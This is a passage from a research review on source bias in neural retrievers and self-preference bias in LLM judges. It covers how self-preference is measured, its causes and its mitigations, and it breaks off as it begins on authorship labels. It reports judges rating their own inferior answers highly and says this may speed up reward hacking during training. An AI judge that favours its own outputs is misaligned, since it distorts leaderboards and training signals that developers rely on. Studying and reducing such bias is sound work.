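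Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) offer independent support in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*. They added the marker "[X]" to 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. At test time, half of the relevant documents carried the marker, so it no longer indicated relevance. The dense retrievers still ranked relevant documents lower when they lacked the marker, but BM25 did not.

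In three larger and newer retrievers, Valentini and colleagues could often tell from a document's vector alone, without the query, whether people had marked the document as relevant. These retrievers found broad, self-contained explanations most easily and had more trouble finding practical guides and fragments, even relevant ones. Polished AI summaries might well benefit, but the study did not compare AI and human text, and its results for these three retrievers are correlations.

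### Remedies and their cost

Developers can correct source bias during training or afterwards. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × max(0, s(q, d_AI) − s(q, d_human))

The penalty applies only when the AI version scores higher, and α sets its strength. As α rose, two retrievers went from favouring AI text to favouring human text. Their search quality on human-written documents held steady or improved.

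Wang and colleagues corrected the scores without retraining by adding a bonus for high perplexity. They needed only 128 examples to set its size. Search quality changed by less than two points on a 100-point scale in 17 of 18 tests. In the remaining test, a BERT-based retriever searching COVID-19 papers dropped from 53.7 to 45.9 and kept nearly half of its bias. The correction can also overshoot. For ANCE in one collection, it moved Relative Δ from −21% to +35%.

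Choosing better negatives, as Huang and colleagues did, removed about three-quarters of the average preference for AI text. Search quality, measured by NDCG over the top five results, fell from 0.493 to 0.475. They also tried removing from each document's vector v the part that separates AI from human text:

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩n

Here n is a vector of length 1 that points from human text towards AI text, and ⟨v, n⟩ is the inner product. After the correction, the five label-trained retrievers kept between 13% and 68% of their average bias. The method also worked on text by a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the correction reduced search quality.

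How far to correct the ranking depends partly on its purpose. Dai and colleagues point out that readers may not care who wrote a useful page, but people who write for the web have less reason to continue if nobody finds their work.

### Being ranked higher and being believed

Dense retrievers don't check whether a document is true. A language model that reads a highly ranked document may still reject its claims or cite another source. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, published in 2025, tested three models that had to cite the documents behind their answers. Telling the models who had written each document changed the quality of their citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written. An AI-written page can therefore rank first in the search results while the model cites a page labelled as human-written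 instead.

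## Do models that grade answers favour their own?

Most judge models rank their own answers higher than other judges rank the same answers. Early measurements exaggerated this bias by including cases where a judge may have picked its own wrong answer only because it could not tell which answer was right.

A judge that favours its own answers moves its own model up a leaderboard. In training, a model learns to write whatever the judge rewards. If the same model writes and judges the answers, its scores may rise without it getting better at the task, as Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Such pairings are easy to create by accident. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks. When a benchmark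 uses one of these judges, any OpenAI model it tests is graded by a model from its own family.

The first report of models favouring their own answers came in 2023 from Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), they described this bias alongside position bias and a preference for long answers. They called it "self-enhancement bias", which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats as another term for self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found it in models judging news summaries and linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Liu, Moosavi and Lin called such judges "narcissistic" the same year. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that these early studies could not distinguish bias from a model correctly choosing its own answers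 because they were better.

### Separating bias from merit

Suppose a judge model compares its own answer with a rival's on many questions. Its self-preference rate, SP, is the average probability that it votes for its own answer. Its true win rate, W, is the share of questions on which its own answer really is better, according to an answer key, human readers or outside judges. The bias is the difference:

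bias = SP − W

This difference combines two kinds of error. Let L be the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and M the rate at which it does so when that answer is better. Then SP = (1 − W) × L + W × M, and the bias becomes

bias = (1 − W) × L − W × (1 − M)

The term (1 − W) × L is credit for inferior answers, and W × (1 − M) is credit that better answers should have received but did not. Take a judge whose answers are better 60% of the time. It picks its own answer in 45% of its losses and 80% of its wins, so

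SP = 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.66

and the bias is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. In 100 comparisons, the judge wrongly picks its own answer 18 times and wrongly rejects it 12 times. It makes 30 mistakes, but the bias reflects only the surplus of 6. If it recognised its own better answers only 70% of the time, it would wrongly reject 18 of them. The bias would then be zero, although the judge would be wrong in 36 comparisons out of 100. Many researchers therefore concentrate on L, the rate at which a judge picks its own inferior answers.

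Both measures can mislead when the judge is weak. A judge that chooses by coin toss has no preference, but it picks its own answer half the time. If its own answers are better only 20% of the time, its measured bias is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and if they are better 80% of the time, it is −0.30.

### Answer keys and outside judges

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers a computer can check: mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

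Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5 72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer to a mathematics problem. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong, so most of its votes for itself could be right even if it missed most of its own errors. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 93 of those pairs and in three of the other four. About 97% of its votes for itself (93 of 96) are then right, even though it missed three of its four errors.

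For the many tasks with no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the reference. That vote favoured Qwen2.5 72B's answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it slightly underrated them. Comparing Qwen's judgements only with Llama's, which favoured Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

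Small models appeared far more biased. Qwen2.5 0.5B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 41.7 points more often than the outside verdict did, while the gap for Qwen2.5 14B was only 2.1 points. But a model with half a billion parameters rarely writes a better answer than one with 70 billion, so the 0.5B model would have shown a similar gap if it had chosen at random.

The outside judges are an imperfect standard. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs, and they gave one model an overall win rate of 66%, while the annotators gave it 63%. This gap is larger than the bias measured in some of the bigger models, so it is hard to say whether those models are biased at all.

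In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to have judges compare only answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer whichever of the two came first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in equally close pairs written by other models.

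LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of its pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

The baseline does not correct for a judge's style preferences, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. It includes each outside pair twice, counting the votes for a different answer each time, so it equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides the same way in both orders, whatever style it prefers. If LongCat prefers the style it writes in, the method counts this as self-preference. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply have preferred the style of the other models.

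### A judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. Roytburg and colleagues compare it to a student who would fail a question in an open exam and now meets it as multiple choice. If the student picks a wrong option, vanity is not the obvious explanation. Their test, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, compares the judge's votes for its own mistakes with its votes for other models' mistakes:

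1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is inferior to a rival's.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one by another model that is also inferior to the rival's, and measure the probability that the judge votes for that.
4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the one in step 2, and average the difference over all such questions.

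The judge in the earlier example picked its own answer in 45% of the cases where that answer was worse. If it also picked other models' worse answers 41% of the time, a preference for its own text could account for only four of those 45 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including both 2025 studies by the Chen teams and the 2024 work on news summaries. They covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In 44% of the experiments, the judges favoured their own inferior answers no more than those of other models.

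| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for other models' inferior answers | Difference in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Llama 3.1 8B made many mistakes as a judge but did not favour its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B clearly did, though this result rests on 20 questions because the model got so few problems wrong. The test also explains the extreme score of Qwen2.5 0.5B. On everyday requests, it chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, as would be expected from random guessing.

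The 89.6% figure is measured from all the votes judges gave to their own inferior answers, including those that guessing would produce, so a large reduction was likely. It is also an average in which negative results offset positive ones. Among the judges with the strongest preference left, about a third to a half of the original figure remains. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers to factual questions 65% of the time, 23 points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers.

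Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the effect to uncertainty, because they found that judges were about as undecided when the inferior answer was their own as when it was another model's. But a judge can also be confidently wrong. On the mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong and Mistral 7B got right, Qwen voted for its own answer with a probability of 99.6%, and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 95%. Who wrote the wrong answer therefore made little difference to these votes, but the comparison does not show why Qwen made the mistake.

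The remaining preference could also arise without favouritism, if the judge repeats its own mistake when grading. A judge that gets 42 both times will choose its own "42" over another model's "37", even if both are wrong. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, factual questions and code, Qwen2.5 72B's preference for its own answer fell from 13 points to 8, while Qwen2.5 32B's stayed at about 12 and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4 to 13. Repeated mistakes therefore cannot explain all of the remaining preference.

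The results for summaries are less certain. GPT-4's summaries were compared with ones by much newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Even when both summaries were worse than a third, the newer model's may have been the better of the two. GPT-4's apparent bias against its own summaries could therefore reflect a real difference in quality.

Most of the judge models date from 2024 and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are older, and the newest is Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. Larger models tended to keep more of their preference for their own answers after the correction, so the average may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

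### Newer judges, and judges of images

Ansari and colleagues tested more recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without knowing who had written them. The researchers kept each answer fixed and compared its rank across judges:

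answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

First place is rank 1, so a positive value means that the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had positive values, averaging 1.22 places. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Its average rank for its own answers | Other judges' average rank for them | Bias in places |
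|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Most of Claude Opus 5's 99.4% win rate reflects merit, because the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Win rates alone would have made Opus look the most biased and Qwen3.8 27B look modest. The gap was more striking for GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually ranked its own answers first or second while the other judges ranked them in the middle.

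Ansari and colleagues did not run Roytburg's control, so some of the bias could come from poor judging. Random errors pull every answer towards the middle of the ranking, which makes a judge with weak answers look biased in its own favour. That could explain Qwen3.8 27B's +0.32, but not Claude Opus 5's result, because random errors would have moved the best answers down. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, so random errors would hardly have moved them.

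Comparing judges shows that they disagree but not which is right, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol's rankings may still have been medically justified. A model that gives weight to a certain kind of evidence will probably include it in its own answers and, as a judge, score answers higher for including it.

The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. It also depended on whether the judges ranked answers or scored them. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Terra may mark all answers strictly, which would lower its scores but not affect its rankings.

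When models give scores, the direction of the bias also varies more from model to model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own answers 0.09 points lower than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored theirs 0.32 and 0.67 points higher. These results and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that self-preference is common but not universal, and that it depends on the model and the grading method.

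Objective criteria do not remove the bias either. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 judges yes-or-no questions with checkable answers, such as whether a program passes a given test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed programs 20 times as often as failed programs by unrelated models. Both error rates were small, because GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests. Its own programs may also contain subtler mistakes than those of weaker models. When the researchers allowed for this by grouping programs by how hard all 12 judges had found them to assess, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. On simple writing instructions, such as a ban on commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own text.

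Models that grade image captions show the same tendency. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models (which read both pictures and text) write captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

The researchers arranged the average scores in a grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They rescaled the columns so that strict and lenient judges had the same average and spread, then did the same to the rows for good and bad writers. In the resulting grid, a positive number for a model judging itself means that it rated its own captions higher than the average judge did. All 12 models had positive numbers for their own captions, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some also favoured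 related models, especially within the LLaVA family.

InternVL2.5 8B had the highest self-preference score, at 3.02 standard deviations, which is close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. But a score in standard deviations does not show how many points a model added to its own captions, because a tiny difference can produce a large score when all the judges nearly agree. In one example with raw scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. That gap includes any difference in how leniently the two judges score in general.

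### What this does to a leaderboard

Even a small bias can matter when the leading models have similar scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compared answers by models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge assessed its own answers, but judges assessed answers from other models in their own family. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

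Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can confuse family bias with answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the votes in their comparisons and the other families an average of 46%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it seemed unbiased. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

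Awuni and colleagues instead kept the family that wrote the answers fixed and changed the judge:

family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other families' judges

The other judges gave Qwen answers 54.4% and Yi answers 42.1%, and each family's own judge gave its answers 7.6 points more. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma and 6.7 overall. The effect did not shrink when the researchers added blind human verdicts on quality for a subset of the pairs.

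They compared this bias with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard that uses a judge model, as it stood in May 2026. The median gap was 1.09 percentage points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7 points. A 6.7-point bias could therefore reorder most of the list, though the two measures differ, so this does not prove that any of those models is in the wrong place. Even if only one of four equally weighted judges came from the candidate's family, the bias would raise its average score by about 1.7 points, still more than the median gap.

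The choice of judges also affected individual verdicts. When one judge in the panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Some of these changes may come from position bias, because the judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

Pombal and colleagues estimated how much models favour their own answers on HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants scored out of 100. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five models and subtracted the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Llama 4 Maverick (−0.2) and Gemma 3 27B (−1.1) were among the models that gave themselves no bonus. A public ranking that used GPT-5 as its only judge could therefore place GPT-5 above a model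 that is 3 or 4 points better.

A bias of a few points doesn't change a ranking when the gaps between models are wide. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged four models on how well they explained the inner workings of neural networks. On one measure, each judge scored the model from its own developer higher than the other judge did. The GPT model got 0.73 from the GPT judge and 0.67 from the Gemini judge, while the Gemini model got 0.90 from the Gemini judge and 0.85 from the GPT judge. Both judges still ranked the four models in the same order. On the other measure, the GPT judge scored GPT's explanations lower than the Gemini judge did.

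The effect on training is less clear. A leaderboard adds the bias once, but a judge scores a model many times during training, so the model can learn to exploit the bias. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, but they have not yet tested this.

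## Why would a model favour its own text, and can the bias be reduced?

Some self-preference remains after researchers account for the quality of the text and for poor judging. It has three main explanations, and more than one may be right.

A model judging text might favour its own writing because it recognises the text as its own. If so, training the model to recognise its text should strengthen the bias, and disguising the text should weaken it. The judge might instead favour any text it finds predictable (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. It should then treat its own text and another model's alike when both are equally predictable. When the prompt says who wrote the text, the judge might favour text labelled as its own. The same text should then score higher when the label names the judge as its author, and the bias should disappear when the judge isn't told who wrote it.

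### Can models recognise their own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on summaries of news articles. The paper uses "recognise" to mean only that a model picks the right text, not that it has any concept of itself. Given its own summary and one by a person or one of the other two models, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from the other models'. When shown a single summary, GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written it, even when it had.

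The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles, until both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. As a check, they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two summaries or their number of vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference.

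That fits the recognition explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. A model that has learned to look for one feature, such as length, may use it to decide both which summary is its own and which is better. The two scores would then be correlated even though neither causes the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove causation. GPT-4 was also the best of the three at recognising its own summaries, yet it showed no bias towards them when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control for poor judging. However, the repeat compared GPT-4 with newer models.

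Some newer models can recognise their own text and others cannot. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave models long stories and articles with multiple-choice questions, and asked for an answer with a short explanation. GPT-OSS 20B later picked out its own answer 76% of the time, Kimi K2 67%, GLM-4.5-Air 46% and Mistral Small 24B 8%. Guessing would give 50%, so Mistral must usually have mistaken the other model's answer for its own, unless the researchers counted choices that changed with the order of the answers as failures. All four models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

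Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. When a model judging a failed program recognised it as its own, it wrongly passed failed tests 1.88 times as often as it did for programs by unrelated models. When it did not recognise its own program, the ratio was 0.72. The gap between the two ratios was smaller for medical answers (1.01 against 0.78), and could have been due to chance for simple writing instructions.

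However, apparent self-recognition may be agreement. A judge that finds a program correct may pass it and also label it as its own. Recognition also poorly explains why a judge would favour related models. GPT-OSS 120B wrongly marked failed tests as passed 6 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models, but 9 times as often for programs by GPT-5, a related model. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot.

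### Disguising the answers

If models favour their own text because they recognise it, disguising that text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge model's answer with synonyms. The first two columns of figures cover pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right.

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | With synonyms | Recognised its own answer | With synonyms |
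|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |

Disguising the answers improved all four judges by 3 to 7 points, but whether a judge recognises its own answers explains the pattern poorly. Mistral Small hardly ever recognised its answers, yet it chose its own wrong answers most often and improved the most.

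Synonyms could also make an answer slightly worse, in which case it would lose votes regardless of who wrote it. Mahbub and Feng therefore showed the altered answers to judges that had not written them, and these judges changed their votes much less. Human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. The disguise can still make a judge vote less often for its own correct answers. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which favoured its own wrong answers more than the two Llama 4 models did.

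Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then picked out their own answers more often than before, and also voted more often for their own mistakes, although Mahbub and Feng had expected the bias to disappear. Even without a difference in style, a judge could still choose the answer it agreed with. No disguise can remove that tendency, because a judge has to rely on its own assessment of what is correct.

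Style still affected the judges' choices when the researchers paired each model's chosen option with the other model's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the other model's correct option when it was paired with their own explanation.

Restyling computer code also reduced the bias, though not always by making the author harder to recognise. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, it chose the correct program 23% of the time before restyling and 55% afterwards, yet it recognised its own program about 14% of the time in both cases. Judging by the percentages, the test probably covered only about 22 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

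Mahbub and Feng's paper came out a month before Roytburg and colleagues showed how much poor judging inflates such figures. On the same reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'.

### Does familiar text seem better?

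Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the votes of eight judge models with human votes on 33,000 conversations, each with answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges.

The researchers then measured each answer's perplexity, which is lower when the judge finds the text more predictable. Four of the six judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four treated their own answers and other models' alike, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they did not test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

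Later work supports a weaker version of this claim. *Fairness or Fluency?* compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, so perplexity accounted for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation in preference.

Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own failed programs 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was close to 1 for medical answers (1.03) and writing instructions (0.94), but these judges had shown little bias on those tasks to begin with. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

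### Scores that follow the label

An answer's style, content and quality are hard to separate. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues avoided the problem of style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received the same 200 one-sentence story constraints describing events, characters, settings or styles. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a single story, without writing the story, and repeated the task 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

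The selections still carried a signature. A simple classifier traced 51% of them to the right model, compared with 10% by chance.

In the blind experiment, all ten models scored every selection three times from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how far the parts depended on each other, and whether the story seemed worth telling. Seven models gave their own selections a higher average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted the model

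score = β₀ + β × own + judge + selector + selection + error

where "own" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The next three terms allow for strict judges, for models that choose well, and for repeated scores of the same selection.

The estimate of β was +0.18 points. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. Such a judge can seem to favour itself if other judges rate its selections low, because it doesn't rate them low too. Excluding these two judges reduced β to +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06).

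Opposite biases can cancel out to give an average near zero. When the researchers included all ten judges and let β vary between them, its standard deviation was 0.41, more than twice the average effect. The experiment is also a limited test of familiarity. A judge's own choices should be familiar to it, but all the sentences came from the same pool, so it had no wording of its own to prefer. The researchers also didn't test whether judges could recognise their selections.

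For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, with nearly equal blind scores. The prompt then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
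|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as foreign. Compared with their blind scores, six judges scored higher under the "own" label and lower under the "foreign" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "foreign" label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

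The "own" label also included a statement that the judge had earlier chosen these sentences as the most useful, so a high score could reflect consistency with that supposed choice rather than favouritism towards itself.

The effect was smaller on research proposals. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 proposals, then had another model even out the style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

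Labels that name a model can have a different effect. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues, in which three commercial models scored blog posts written by models. The posts carried no label, a true label or one of two false labels. Scores rose when the label said Claude and fell when it said Gemini. Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations.

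Panickssery and colleagues had already found in 2024 that swapping the labels on two summaries could reverse the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though the effect was clear in only one of their two news collections. Removing authorship labels is therefore a simple precaution wherever a judge does not need them. Removing them is harder in self-refinement, where a model revises its own drafts and the prompt usually identifies them as its own.

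### Changing how the judge works

A developer can also leave the answers alone and alter the judge's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. Roytburg and colleagues tried this in an earlier paper, *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). One of their methods collects cases in which the judge gave biased and unbiased verdicts, and takes the difference between the average activations:

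v = average activation in unbiased cases − average activation in biased cases

While the judge works, the method adds αv to the activation h at one layer, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-5. Mahbub and Feng report that the steering also reversed roughly half of the judge's correct decisions. The method was developed before the control for poor judging was introduced.

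In April 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that judges voted less often for their own wrong answers on mathematics, factual questions and code if they reasoned step by step at length before the verdict. But reasoning can make a judge more accurate in general, which would reduce its votes for any wrong answer, including its own. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, they found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces favouritism.

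Other results from 2026 are also discouraging. When Pombal and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high on writing instructions, its self-preference ratio fell from 1.71 to 1.60, well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 1.56 to 1.63. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

Yang and colleagues had more success with structured scoring. The judge picked the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices decided the winner. This makes it harder for one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, to settle the comparison. In four models with a strong bias, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Much of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat,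 whose bias fell by 70%. The other three must have averaged a reduction of 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Their measure also picks up a general preference for a certain style, so some of the drop may be in that preference rather than in self-preference.

Self-preference also depends on how judges are asked to evaluate answers. Pombal and colleagues found much less of it when judges checked an answer against a list of criteria, or gave it a score, than when they compared two answers directly. On medical answers, vague criteria led to more bias than precise ones. With criteria about communication, the odds that a judge would overrate an answer were 6.5 times as high for its own answer as for others, though this estimate is very uncertain (range about 1.1 to 38). Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias.

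Panels of different models help because, in a majority vote of five, a biased judge changes the result only when the other four are evenly split. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel with one judge from each of five model families. On its own, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the few tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. The panel reduced the ratio between the two rates from 20 to about 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. The panel made no clear difference on writing instructions.

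Four of the five panel members had not written GPT-5's programs, so part of the remaining ratio probably comes from mistakes that are hard for any judge to spot. The judges also made some of the same errors. On tests that every model's program had failed, they agreed more often than chance about which to pass.

How to choose the panel is less clear. Pombal and colleagues recommend accurate judges above all, but their analysis of 2,497 possible panels measured the average bias of the members judging alone, not the bias of their joint vote. On that measure, more accurate members had more bias. Leaving out only the model under test isn't enough, because GPT-5 wrongly passed failed tests 12 times as often for GPT-OSS 120B, a model from the same developer, as for unrelated models.

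## What changes when a text is labelled as written by an AI or a person?

Models usually judge a text less favourably when it is labelled as AI-written, even though many prefer AI-written text when it is unlabelled. This penalty can decide a close choice between two texts, but on a rating scale it is often tiny, and in some models and tasks it disappears.

To measure the effect of a label, researchers show the same text with a true label, a false one or none. Comparing a true label with no label mixes the effect of the named author with the effect of having a label at all. Comparing a true label with a false one isolates the effect of the named author, because the judge sees a label both times.

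### Choosing between two texts

Labels have their largest effects when a judge must pick a winner. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest one in the same 30 styles, such as science fiction, Cockney or a sonnet. In 2025, they asked 556 people and 13 models to read the pairs and pick the version that better matched the named style. Each person saw either no labels, true labels or swapped labels, while the models judged the pairs under all three conditions.

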